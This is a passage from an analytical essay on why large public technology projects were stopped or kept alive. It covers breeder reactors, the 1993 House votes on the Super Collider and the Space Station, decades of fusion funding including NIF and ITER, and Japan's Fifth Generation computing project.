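The survival of these programmes does not show that breeders have become competitive. None of the three governments needs yearly approval from a legislature that might refuse it. While India's reactor was under construction, the country's regulator reported to a commission whose chairman ran the department building the reactor.

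### What did the stopping?

In 1986, Kitschelt compared breeder policy in the United States, France and West Germany. By then Congress had ended Clinch River, Superphénix had just started up and Kalkar was waiting for its permit. He considered four kinds of theory, each suggesting a different pattern.

| What shapes policy | What one would expect | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of the issue | Similar politics and results everywhere | All four reactors closed, but 33 years apart |
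| Domestic structures, meaning how a state is organised | France finishes, while the United States and West Germany stall | Kalkar never opened, but France closed Superphénix |
| Political coalitions | Projects end when their supporters lose power or change sides | True of Clinch River and Superphénix, not of Monju |
| The international system | Countries that lack uranium persist longest | India persisted, while Japan and France eventually stopped |

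Domestic structures best explained the evidence available in 1986. Kitschelt attributes the American and German demonstration projects' lag of three or four years behind France entirely to institutional difficulties. Later events suggest that institutions explain how far a project gets more reliably than whether it survives. The centralised French state built a full-sized breeder faster than anyone else and then closed it. Institutions can also change, as they did in Japan, which kept Monju while the officials reviewing it tended to endorse the plans they received and gave it up soon after creating a regulator that did not.

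Accidents explain only part of the difference. Clinch River and Kalkar never ran, so neither could have had one, and Monju was not abandoned until 21 years after its fire. Russia kept operating its breeders despite many fires. The more important effect of an accident was to stop a reactor for so long that its owner needed new permission to run it, which gave courts and regulators a chance to refuse. Chernobyl also strengthened opponents of Germany's programme.

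Neither a regulator nor a change of government forced Britain to wind down its breeder programme. In 1982 Margaret Thatcher's government called the fast reactor strategically important. In 1988 the same government cut its yearly funding from £105 million to £10 million and decided to end support for the prototype in Scotland in 1994. The state electricity board had refused to pay for a full-sized reactor. Britain had already spent more than £2.4 billion, and officials estimated that a commercial design would take another 25 to 30 years. Economics is the most plausible explanation, although trouble with the prototype's steam generators and the reaction to Chernobyl had also weakened support.

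Poor economics explains why none of the Western programmes led to a commercial fleet, but not when each one ended. Clinch River ended six years after the American cost estimate of 1977, Kalkar after 14 years, Superphénix after 20 and Monju after 39. The order roughly follows how easily someone outside the programme could refuse it money or permission. American opponents could try to block the money at every appropriation. The German state had to approve each stage, and French opponents had to wait for a licence to challenge. In Japan, a high court ruled against Monju's licence in 2003, but the Supreme Court restored it two years later, and no other outside body refused until 2015.

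## Why did Congress stop the Super Collider and keep the Space Station in 1993?

On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted by 216 to 215 to keep paying for NASA's space station. The next day it voted by 280 to 150 to stop the Superconducting Super Collider, so at least 66 members backed the station but not the collider. The two votes offer an unusually close approximation to a controlled comparison, because both projects had far exceeded their cost estimates and the same House voted on them under the same pressure to cut the deficit.

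### Two projects over budget

The collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator. Its magnets would steer two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel south of Dallas and make them collide at 40 trillion electronvolts. Physicists hoped to find out from the collisions what gives elementary particles their mass. The station was to be an orbiting laboratory with a permanent crew. Ronald Reagan approved the station in 1984 and the collider in 1987.

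| | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $5.3 billion | $8 billion |
| Estimate in 1993 | Over $11 billion | $31.3 billion before that year's redesign, about $25 billion after it |
| Spent by 1993 | About $2 billion, including money from Texas | $9–11 billion |
| Completion date, first and in 1993 | 1996, then 2002 | 1994, then about 2001 |
| Built by 1993 | 11 miles of tunnel | Little hardware, none of it in orbit |
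| Foreign partners | $15 million received of $1.7 billion sought | Europe, Canada and Japan, under a 1988 agreement |
| Requested for 1994 | $640 million | $2.1 billion |

Most of the collider's figures come from *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes 1993), testimony by a GAO director. Most of the station's come from *NASA's Space Station Program* (Smith 2001), testimony by a Congressional Research Service analyst. The station's first estimate is not directly comparable with the later ones because it was in 1984 prices, left out the launches and covered two uncrewed platforms that NASA later dropped.

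Auditors thought both agencies were still understating the cost. GAO's *Space Station* (1993) put the cost of the existing station design at $43 billion up to 2000 and at least $78 billion more by 2027. The Department of Energy had left $1.2 billion out of its 1991 estimate for the collider, including the cost of the detectors that would record the collisions.

### How the votes went

| Date | Chamber | Super Collider | Space station |
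|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | House | – | Keep, 240–173 |
| June 1992 | House | End, 232–181 | – |
| 23–24 June 1993 | House | End, 280–150 | Keep, 216–215 |
| 28 June 1993 | House | – | Keep, 220–196 |
| September 1993 | Senate | Keep, 57–42 | Keep, by 19 votes |
| 19 October 1993 | House | End, 282–143 | – |
| 29 June 1994 | House | – | Keep, 278–155 |

The collider survived its first defeat in the House, in 1992, because negotiators from the two chambers put the money back into the final bill. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *SSC Critics Continue Opposition* (1993) describes the opponents' "bitter outrage". In October 1993 the negotiators again funded the collider in full, and the House sent the bill back to them with orders to end the project. By then the vote was also about whether a few members of the appropriations committees could overrule the rest of the House. The Senate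 gave way and passed the whole spending bill by 89 to 11, with $640 million to close out the collider's contracts.

In September the Senate voted to keep both projects, the station by a margin of 19 votes and the collider by 15. Whatever led Congress to treat them differently therefore mattered mainly in the House.

### Pressures that fell on both

The deficit made both projects vulnerable, but it cannot explain why the House kept the more expensive one. Canceling the station would have saved more than three times as much in 1994 as canceling the collider.

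The 1992 election brought in more than 110 new members, many of whom had promised to cut spending. Most of the newcomers voted to kill both projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Local and Global Reasons to Fund a Space Station*. In the key House vote on the collider, 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed it, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). More than 60 per cent of the returning members also opposed it. Without the newcomers, the collider would still have lost, and the station would probably have won comfortably.

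Both projects also had a reputation for bad management. A panel led by Charles Vest, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that NASA, as it was then organised, could not build this station or any other. Separate offices controlled the station's development and science budgets, so nobody was responsible for the total. At the collider, the contractor produced its first monthly cost report in December 1992, and its cost data were still inaccurate six months later. Physicists also clashed with engineers from the defence industry over how to run the project.

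Members of Congress who distrusted the management of the two projects could vote for a reform plan for the station, but the collider did not yet have one. NASA accepted a 30 per cent cut in the station's workforce and a clearer chain of command. Louis Stokes, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, made his support depend on these changes. The Department of Energy replaced the collider's construction manager, but it did not expect a firm new cost estimate until June 1994.

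### Contracts in one state or forty

Many other states hoped to host the collider until the Department of Energy chose Texas in 1988. Basuchoudhary, Pecorino and Shughart (1999), in *Reversal of Fortune*, found that representatives from the losing states were significantly more likely than others to switch from supporting the project to opposing it. But the House voted 331 to 92 to start construction in 1989, after Texas had won, so losing the contest probably did not turn members against the collider immediately, but left them with little reason to defend it when the cost rose.

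The Los Angeles Times' *Billions in O.C. Pacts Ride on Space Lab Fight* reported that NASA told Congress the station benefited 2,000 businesses in 40 states. Officials estimated that about 70,000 jobs were directly or indirectly connected with the station, while the collider directly employed about 2,000 people. AIP saw the number and spread of the station's jobs as a reason for the different outcomes. A spokesman for the collider agreed, and said the collider was large enough to be visible but too small for its jobs to protect it.

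The location of the jobs is probably not the whole explanation. A third of California's representatives voted to end the station, although their state stood to gain the most from it. The collider also did much better in the Senate, where Texas had 2 per cent of the votes, than in the House, where it had about 7 per cent. If the collider's main weakness had been that its jobs were in one state, it should have done worse in the Senate.

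### Partners abroad

Foreign partners gave the government a reason to keep the station, even though they did little to reduce the American bill. Clinton cited the country's international commitments when he announced his support in the *Statement on the Space Station Program* (1993). An official at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993) said that the talks with partners were about cheaper engineering, not cash. Cancelling would have let down three allies, which discouraged withdrawal, although less than the treaty did for Concorde.

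The collider needed foreign money but had almost none. By January 1993 the Department of Energy was confident of obtaining only $400 million of its $1.7 billion target, and even that was unlikely to arrive quickly. In *A bridge too far*, Riordan (2016) traces the shortage to the Reagan administration's decision to promote the collider as a way to restore American leadership in particle physics, which left little to offer other countries except a junior role.

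In early 1993, Clinton's officials considered asking the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion for the collider. According to a White House memo from March, the National Security Council objected strongly because the request might suggest that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter requesting the money. Riordan thinks a Japanese contribution might have kept the project alive. It would have answered House opponents' repeated complaint about the lack of foreign money. According to AIP, the Senate cared much less about this issue, so the lack of foreign money fits the difference between the chambers better than the explanation about Texas does.

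### Did Russia save the station?

Russia joined the station as a partner on 2 September 1993, more than two months after the House had voted by a one-vote margin to keep it. Russia's entry therefore cannot explain that vote, although some members may have expected Russia to join. In June, White House officials had told reporters that they had not yet discussed a Russian role beyond possibly using Soyuz capsules as lifeboats, but Vest's panel had already recommended an orbit that Russian rockets could reach.

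The announcement did not make the station safe at once either. The Senate voted soon afterwards to keep it by 19 votes, the narrowest margin in its eight votes on the station between 1991 and 1998. By June 1994 the House margin had grown to 123 votes, which AIP (1994) attributed to the redesign, lower costs and the agreement with Russia. That agreement probably helped to secure the station after it had survived its most dangerous vote.

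Smith suggests that the administration's motive was mostly diplomatic. It wanted Russia to follow international limits on missile exports, and Russia agreed to do so at the same time. The end of the Cold War gave the station a new purpose and a new partner, but *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, includes it among the reasons the collider became hard to sustain, along with a recession and tight budgets. Concern for Russia also helped keep the White House from asking Japan to pay for the collider.

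### A smaller station, a slower collider

Clinton publicly supported both projects, but he scaled back the station and lengthened the collider's construction schedule. NASA offered him three station designs, and he chose one that needed 13 assembly flights, compared with 20 for the version closest to the original. His officials said it would cost $8 billion to $9 billion less to reach a permanent crew. Members of Congress could therefore vote for the station and still claim to have cut spending.

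Clinton's budget kept the collider at its full size but reduced its planned yearly funding and delayed completion by three years. The Department of Energy estimated that this would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to the cost. A study by the collider's own laboratory found that if federal funding were held at $550 million a year, overheads and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money and the collider would never be finished. Clinton's budget allowed $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more in each of the next two years, and relied on a sharp rise in 1998.

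Physicists had rejected a smaller machine in 1990. Wolfgang Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, wanted to lower the energy to 35 TeV, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Others replied that only 40 TeV would guarantee a discovery. A smaller collider would also have been more like the one planned by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and opponents were already asking why Americans did not join that project instead.

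Riordan and colleagues think that a 20 TeV machine, or an extension of an existing laboratory, would probably have survived. CERN's Large Hadron Collider gives this some support. It was designed for 14 TeV, its cost rose from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs, and it found the Higgs boson in 2012 at about half its planned energy. But CERN's budget does not depend on yearly votes in a parliament that could end the project, and more than 20 countries had promised money before construction was approved. Those arrangements may explain the collider's success as much as its smaller size does.

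A space station can lose a module and still be useful, but a particle accelerator needs a complete ring. By 1993 it was also late to change the Super Collider's design.

Presidential effort probably mattered less than the design. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, credited an intense telephone campaign for the wider margin in the second House vote on the station. But support rose only from 216 votes to 220, while opposition fell from 215 to 196, partly because fewer members voted. Clinton asked Congress to fund the collider in his *Letter to Representative William H. Natcher on the Superconducting Super Collider* (1993), but Texas's new Republican senator, Kay Bailey Hutchison, complained that he had not tried to help. Even a campaign as successful as the station's would have left the collider far behind in votes.

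### What two cases can separate

The deficit, new members and bad management threatened both projects, so they probably do not explain why Congress kept only one. Russia joined the station too late to affect the House votes. The other differences all favoured the station. It had more contractors, committed partners, a redesign and about five times as much past spending, and members found human spaceflight easier to understand than particle physics. Two cases cannot show which of these persuaded the members who backed only the station. Checking which contracts those members' districts had received would help, but it would not isolate the effect of the foreign partners, because every member could take them into account.

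### The same dispute in 2026

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis programme of crewed Moon flights, has recently faced a similar threat. In May 2025 the White House proposed retiring it after its third flight, but two months later Congress provided $4.1 billion for the fourth and fifth. The rocket sent astronauts around the Moon in 2026. At almost the same time, the White House proposed some of the deepest cuts in NASA's history, mostly to science (Brown, 2026, *In 2026 NASA flew astronauts around the Moon for the first time*).

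NASA has since shrunk Artemis. It cancelled a more powerful upper stage for the rocket, the stage's adapter, a second launch tower, and the living quarters for Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit. The contracts for this hardware had reached $5.9 billion, according to *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026). DoNews' *NASA取消阿尔忒弥斯计划四项关键项目* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of the audit, gives the original total as $2.8 billion and the longest delay as seven years.

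The rocket's history so far resembles the station's, since Congress protected a programme with contractors in many states and NASA then cut its most troubled parts. Foreign partners may not be enough to protect a project. Europe, Canada and Japan had also joined Gateway, but their involvement did not save its living quarters, perhaps because NASA could drop the quarters without ending Artemis.

Artemis was still under way when NASA's administrator gave an update in late October (*Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). According to AIP, Congress had until 11 December to settle NASA's next budget, and Senate appropriators had proposed modest increases for the agency's science while House appropriators had not.

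## Why has fusion been funded for decades without a power plant?

The American government began paying for fusion research in 1951, and in 1980 Congress set a target of having a demonstration power plant by 2000. No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid. The government has abandoned one large machine after another but has never stopped funding the research.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Because nuclei repel each other, researchers must heat the fuel to around 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. Researchers must also keep the plasma dense enough, for long enough, for many nuclei to fuse. Some machines hold it in place with magnetic fields, most often in a ring-shaped device called a tokamak. Others use lasers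 to crush a small fuel capsule so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain how density, temperature and time together determine the gain, *Q*. This is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heats the plasma. At a gain of 1 the plasma breaks even, but a power plant built around it would still lose energy. The plant has to turn heat into electricity and then use some of that electricity to heat the plasma, with losses at both steps. If turbines convert a share *t* of the heat, and the heating system delivers a share *h* of its electricity to the plasma, the plant breaks even when

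*t* × *h* × (*Q* + 1) = 1

If 40 per cent of the electricity used for heating reaches the plasma, and 40 per cent of the plant's heat becomes electricity, the gain, *Q*, has to be 5.25 just to keep the plasma heated. That leaves no power for magnets, refrigerators and pumps, or for customers. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service, says that a working reactor needs a gain above 10.

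### The machines died and the field survived

Congress treated fusion as a small scientific programme until the early 1970s. Then energy prices rose, and the tokamak, a Soviet invention, began to give much better results than earlier devices. The American fusion budget grew from $33 million in 1972 to $312 million in 1977. Adjusted for inflation, the 1977 budget was the largest of the programme's first 50 years.

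Members of Congress were often in more of a hurry than the officials who ran the research. In 1976 officials said a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010, but the committee in charge told them to aim for the late 1990s. The Department of Energy called an early version of the 1980 law unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program*. President Carter was more hopeful, and his statement on signing the final version, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (Carter, 1980), mentioned "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve a controlled fusion reaction.

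The Department of Energy had estimated that building a demonstration plant by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion in 1981 prices. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act authorised the faster programme, but Congress never appropriated the money. On Rowberg's figures, Congress provided about $5 billion in the same prices between 1981 and 2000. By 1983, the department had revised its strategy to fit smaller budgets, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act*. Oil prices were falling, and in 1984 a House committee expressed concern at the department's view that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away.

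The shortage of money fell mainly on new machines.

| Machine | Purpose | End | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFTF-B | Approach breakeven in a straight magnetic tube | 1986 | Complete, never switched on |
| CIT | Produce a plasma that heats itself | Early 1990s | Design |
| TPX | Hold a plasma steady for long periods | 1995 | Design |
| American share of ITER | Design a reactor-sized tokamak with foreign partners | 1998 | Design |
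| NCSX | Test a ring with a twisted shape | 2008 | Major parts made |

The Mirror Fusion Test Facility, MFTF-B, was the most expensive of the American machines on this list. It used a "magnetic mirror", a tube whose stronger fields at each end push the plasma back towards the middle. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* puts its cost at $372 million and says its 58-metre vacuum vessel had the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world. The Department of Energy mothballed it in 1986, shortly after the ceremonies marking its completion. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* recounts how Pete Stark, a California congressman, pleaded for the "just-completed and never-used" machine at a House hearing but could not save it.

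Unlike the Kalkar breeder, which a state government blocked, MFTF-B lost out to a rival design in its own field, the tokamak. The construction money was already spent, and every year of operation would have taken money from tokamaks that were performing better, so closing it may well have been right. Stopping was also fairly cheap. Livermore's scientists went to work on tokamaks elsewhere, and three years later the laboratory was reusing $11 million worth of the magnets to test materials for ITER, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

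NCSX, a fusion machine at Princeton, was a stellarator, a design that needs no large current in the plasma but has magnets with very complicated shapes. The US Department of Energy cancelled it in 2008, after its estimated cost had risen from about $100 million to about $170 million and its completion date had slipped by four years. Germany finished a much larger stellarator in 2015, also late and over budget.

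The research programme itself came closest to ending in the mid-1990s, but Congress shrank and redefined it instead. Congress cut its budget by about a third, from $373 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996, although Rowberg's text gives the cut as 40 per cent. It also told the department to concentrate on plasma science and alternatives to the tokamak. The programme changed its name from Magnetic Fusion Energy to Fusion Energy Sciences, and in 1998 Congress moved it from the energy budget to the science budget.

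Rowberg attributes fusion's continued funding partly to the distance of its goal. Nobody expected fusion to replace oil or ordinary nuclear power soon, so it had no immediate competitor, and Congress judged it by its scientific progress, much as it judged particle physics. The synthetic fuels programme, by contrast, had to compete with oil from the start. Fusion was also cheap for a megaproject. Appropriations for magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000 totalled about $15.8 billion in 2000 prices, not much more than the Super Collider alone would have cost.

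### A laser with a second job

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's next giant machine, had a far worse record on cost and schedule than MFTF-B, but the government kept it. NIF fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a fuel capsule a few millimetres wide. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and wanted to study the conditions inside an exploding warhead without setting one off. NIF was meant to provide some of this data as part of "stockpile stewardship", the programme that checks whether ageing weapons still work.

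The estimate for building the laser rose from about $1.2 billion to more than $2.2 billion, and related costs brought the total to about $3.5 billion. Livermore finished it in 2009, at least five years late. The laboratory then had until the end of September 2012 to achieve ignition, meaning more fusion energy out than laser energy in. It missed the deadline, and its best shots released fusion energy equal to less than 1 per cent of the laser's energy.

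The department responded by giving more of the laser's time to weapons experiments while continuing a smaller ignition effort. Livermore soon dropped its plans for a laser power plant. Over the following decade, physicists changed the capsules and the laser pulses, and on 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that by May 2025 eight shots had exceeded a gain of 1 and the best had reached 4.13.

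These gains are measured against only the laser light that reaches the target. NIF draws roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and even the best of the eight shots released less than 3 per cent as much energy. NIF was built for weapons research, so its designers did not need to make the laser efficient.

The comparison with MFTF-B suggests that NIF's military purpose mattered a great deal. Both machines were built at the same laboratory, and NIF's overrun alone exceeded the whole cost of MFTF-B, even after adjusting for inflation. When Congress created the Department of Energy, it moved laser fusion into the nuclear weapons account, so NIF did not have to compete with tokamaks for money. NIF also had no rival of similar power that could take over its experiments, so it is hard to say how much of its protection from cancellation came from the weapons mission.

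A second purpose can protect a project that fails at its first only if the project can still serve the second. NIF produced useful data on hot, dense matter whether or not a capsule ignited. The space shuttle, by contrast, lost many of its intended customers and depended on new ones. NIF's weapons role also hindered energy research, because weapons experiments took up much of the laser's time and the government classified a significant part of the work.

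### ITER's moving dates

ITER began as a proposal for international cooperation in 1985. The United States helped design it, but Congress ended American participation in 1998. House appropriators doubted that the tokamak was the best approach and that the other partners would pay. Their doubts had some basis, because the partners had just postponed the decision to build. Leaving was easy because nobody had yet signed a construction agreement. Europe, Japan and Russia then redesigned the machine to cost about half as much, and President George W. Bush announced in 2003 that the United States would return.

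Under the plan that followed, ITER would produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, for 400 seconds at a time, but it would not generate electricity.

| Plan | First plasma or start of research | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Cost, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | About 2020 | 2027 | $10 billion |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | $5.2 billion more |
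| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | Another $5.2 billion |

The costs come from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and are more uncertain than they appear, because each partner contributes mostly components and keeps its own accounts. The European Union, which pays almost half, now expects its share to cost €25.8 billion.

How late ITER is depends on the milestone. Physics World reported that the 2024 plan put first operation back by almost a decade. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) puts the delay to experiments with deuterium and tritium at about four years. Both are right because the two plans order the work differently. Under the old plan, first plasma was a brief, weak test of an incomplete machine, and engineers would then have spent years adding the missing parts. The new plan installs most of those parts first. Managers had known since October 2020 that they could not meet the 2025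 date, but they took nearly four years to present a new plan. They blamed the pandemic, difficult new components, poor quality control and over-optimistic planning.

The United States came closest to leaving the ITER fusion project again in 2014. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) reported that the estimated cost of the American share had risen from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion and that its completion date had slipped by 20 years. Physics Today reported that an internal estimate had reached $6.5 billion. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the Department of Energy, tried to use the next budget to end American participation, according to AIP, but the United States stayed and kept paying.

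Governments have kept funding ITER partly because leaving the treaty is costly and partly because the project pays for work at home. The American contribution consists mainly of parts that American laboratories and companies design and make, so a vote to leave would also have threatened those contracts. Each of the six partners other than Europe pays only about 9 per cent of the total but can learn from the whole machine, which makes ITER easier to defend than a national reactor of the same size. Russia has remained a partner despite European sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026).

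Recent news from the site is better. ITER (2025) reported being slightly ahead of schedule and under planned spending for 2024 and 2025, but only against a plan its managers had just rewritten. In late November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of the main chamber's nine sections into place, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and they expect to install the last two by mid-2027.

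The partners still have to decide whether to continue ITER after its founding agreement expires. The European Court of Auditors points out that the agreement runs out in 2042, while the 2024 plan continues to 2059. The ITER Council can extend the agreement by ten years, to 2052, but the auditors warn that some members might refuse to sign an extension. The council has used the 2024 plan as a working reference without formally approving it. A separate French decree requires the reactor to be operating by April 2037 unless France grants more time. A government that wanted to leave cheaply could let the agreement expire in 2042, three years after experiments with the full fuel are due to begin.

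### Has fusion always been decades away?

The complaint that fusion is always decades away roughly describes the official forecasts, which Rowberg collected from the records of Congress.

| Year of forecast | Goal | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Demonstration reactor | Late 1990s |
| 1976 | Demonstration reactor | 2005–2010 |
| 1980 | Demonstration plant | 2000 |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power | 2024–2034 |
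| 1990 | Commercial fusion | 2025 |
| 2000 | Commercial plant, at existing budgets | As late as 2050 |

The predicted wait for fusion power grew from about 25 years in the first forecast to as much as 50 in the last. Anyone who knew the earlier forecasts had good reason to distrust the later ones.

Measured performance did improve, at least until the late 1990s. Fusion power in tokamaks rose almost a trillionfold in about 30 years. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, reached a gain of about two-thirds, which is still the record for any tokamak. JET later released more energy in single experiments, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023, but with gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators were testing long pulses and methods for ITER, not trying for a record gain.

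The tokamak record has stood for nearly 30 years mainly because beating it required a larger or stronger machine, and governments were relying mostly on ITER to provide one. Continued funding therefore produced rapid progress while governments were building new tokamaks, and much slower progress while they waited for a shared one. NIF's results improved greatly over the same period, but it had a separate budget.

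Supporters of fusion reply that the forecasts assumed money that never came. Rowberg thinks that with enough funding, a demonstration plant might have been running on the dates officials projected in the 1970s. Underfunding must explain part of the delay, since Congress provided less than half of what the 1980 plan required, but it cannot explain all of it. NIF missed its ignition target even though its laser was complete and its campaign was well funded, and many of ITER's delays came from faulty or difficult components. With a working plasma, engineers would still have to breed tritium, protect the reactor walls and extract the heat economically, and Rowberg expected those problems to be as hard as the physics.

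Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on the alternative it is compared with. Researchers have learned about plasmas from it, but they do not yet know what a kilowatt-hour from a fusion plant would cost, which is what would decide the matter for an energy ministry.

### Private money arrives

Private investors have begun to pay for fusion machines that governments would not fund. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted 53 companies that had raised almost $10 billion by July 2025, about five times the total in 2021. The best-funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a tokamak in Massachusetts that it hopes will exceed breakeven years before ITER starts research. In December 2025 Trump Media announced a merger worth about $6 billion with TAE Technologies, another fusion company.

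Published results from private machines are still modest. Wurzel and Hsu, one of whom works for a venture capital firm, compile them using the "triple product", which is density multiplied by temperature and confinement time. A British company's tokamak, ST40, reached a temperature close to what a reactor needs, but its triple product was several hundred times smaller than a reactor needs. The Canadian firm General Fusion compressed a plasma to almost 200 times its original density, but the temperature of the nuclei rose by only about 5 per cent because the plasma lost heat faster than the compression could add it.

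American public spending on fusion has not kept up with official enthusiasm. Congress provided about $790 million for fusion science in 2025, the same as in 2024 and little more than half the 1977 level after inflation. The administration asked for about $745 million for 2026. In June 2026 the Department of Energy published a road map for commercial fusion within about ten years and put a new Office of Fusion in charge of it, but the budget request for 2027 again proposed a cut, of roughly $40 million (Marshall 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

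European governments have also changed their targets. France announced a ten-year strategy in November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026), and Britain invited bids for £138 million of work on a prototype power plant (nuclear-news, *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme*, 2026). On 2 December the European Commission promised to have rules, finance and industrial support ready for commercial plants by 2034. Feore points out in *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026) that this is not a date for generating electricity, so the Commission could meet it without a working reactor.

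Private firms could also make public programmes easier to cancel. A company that demonstrates a smaller, cheaper reactor before 2039 would give ITER's partners a reason to let the agreement lapse, and the European auditors list competition from other fusion projects among the risks to ITER's relevance. If the leading companies fail instead, governments will have to decide whether the fault lies in the companies' designs or in fusion itself. So far, governments have attributed each disappointing result to the particular machine.

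## How did the Strategic Computing Initiative and the Fifth Generation project end?

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason with knowledge as well as do arithmetic. In 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. Both programmes lasted about ten years without producing the intelligent machines their sponsors had described, but no legislature voted to cancel them. The Japanese project ran one year past its planned end, while DARPA's managers gradually gave up on machine intelligence and turned their programme towards faster computers.

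### Japan's inference machines

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose a rule lets a passenger board if she has a ticket and a valid passport. To find out whether someone may board, the computer looks up the rule and checks its two conditions. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. Two processors could check the ticket and the passport at the same time, so MITI's planners hoped that machines with hundreds of processors would reason fast enough to translate languages, understand speech and give expert advice.

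MITI set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which borrowed its engineers from Japanese companies. KubeDojo's online history, *The Japanese Threat*, dates the plan's three stages to 1982–84, 1985–88 and 1989–92. ICOT first developed basic techniques on existing machines, then built parts of the new system, and finally assembled prototypes. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The cost was less than half the usual threshold for a megaproject, although politicians abroad reacted as if the project were much larger.

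ICOT built five models of parallel inference machine, one of them with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Its system performed about 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. But ICOT had narrowed its aims. The 1982 announcement stressed AI and easier communication between people and computers, whereas by the mid-1980s ICOT was concentrating on fast machines for logic programs and databases.

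Hardly anyone outside the project wanted such a machine, because ordinary workstations had become much better at running logic programs and companies could use logic programming without buying a special computer. In 1982 it had been reasonable to expect a processor designed for logic to beat an ordinary one. But ordinary microprocessors sold in such numbers that their makers could pay for a faster design every few years, while ICOT built a handful of machines over a decade. Compilers, which translate a program into a processor's own instructions, also improved.

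The long plan may have made the mismatch worse. At the end of the second stage, ICOT's conference still focused mainly on logic programming, according to *The 1988 International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1989), and the third stage committed the project to the same approach for another four years. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a June 1992 New York Times report, which concluded that Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the project, told the newspaper that people were criticising it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

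### The evaluators of 1992

That month ICOT held a closing conference and invited foreign researchers to evaluate the project. Their verdicts were much kinder than the newspaper's. Treleaven, a British computer scientist, called it a major success in his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992). He accepted that the forecasts for speech had been too ambitious, but rejected the complaint that MITI should not have relied solely on logic, arguing that it had no real alternative in 1982. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised ICOT for showing that engineers could use logic to design machines and software together.

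Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, was more doubtful. He had hoped that ten years of work would prove logic programming superior and that commercial products would be well on their way, but neither had happened. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications once the machines were ready, but more on ICOT developing the applications in an artificial setting, when the people who needed them should have done it. According to Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, most foreign researchers considered the project's abstract vision a great success and its lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Tick thought they had overlooked the training of a new generation of researchers.

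These evaluators were not neutral. Tick had spent a year as a visiting researcher at ICOT, and Shapiro worked on logic programming. Shapiro described the evaluation workshop as "psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia", whose members stood up one after another to praise the project and urge two MITI officials to extend it. The evaluators' praise is therefore weaker evidence than their concession that the project had produced neither competitive machines nor commercial use.

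MITI did not give the Fifth Generation team the long extension they wanted. It offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, and allowed a year for final evaluation. It then paid for a two-year follow-on, in which engineers adapted the software to ordinary computers, and ICOT closed in March 1995. By then MITI had started another long computing programme, Real World Computing, which it chose and organised in the same way. Treleaven thought the new plan was almost identical to the Fifth Generation's, with every reference to logic replaced by "neural networks", meaning systems that learn from examples.

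### A pyramid with three weapons on top

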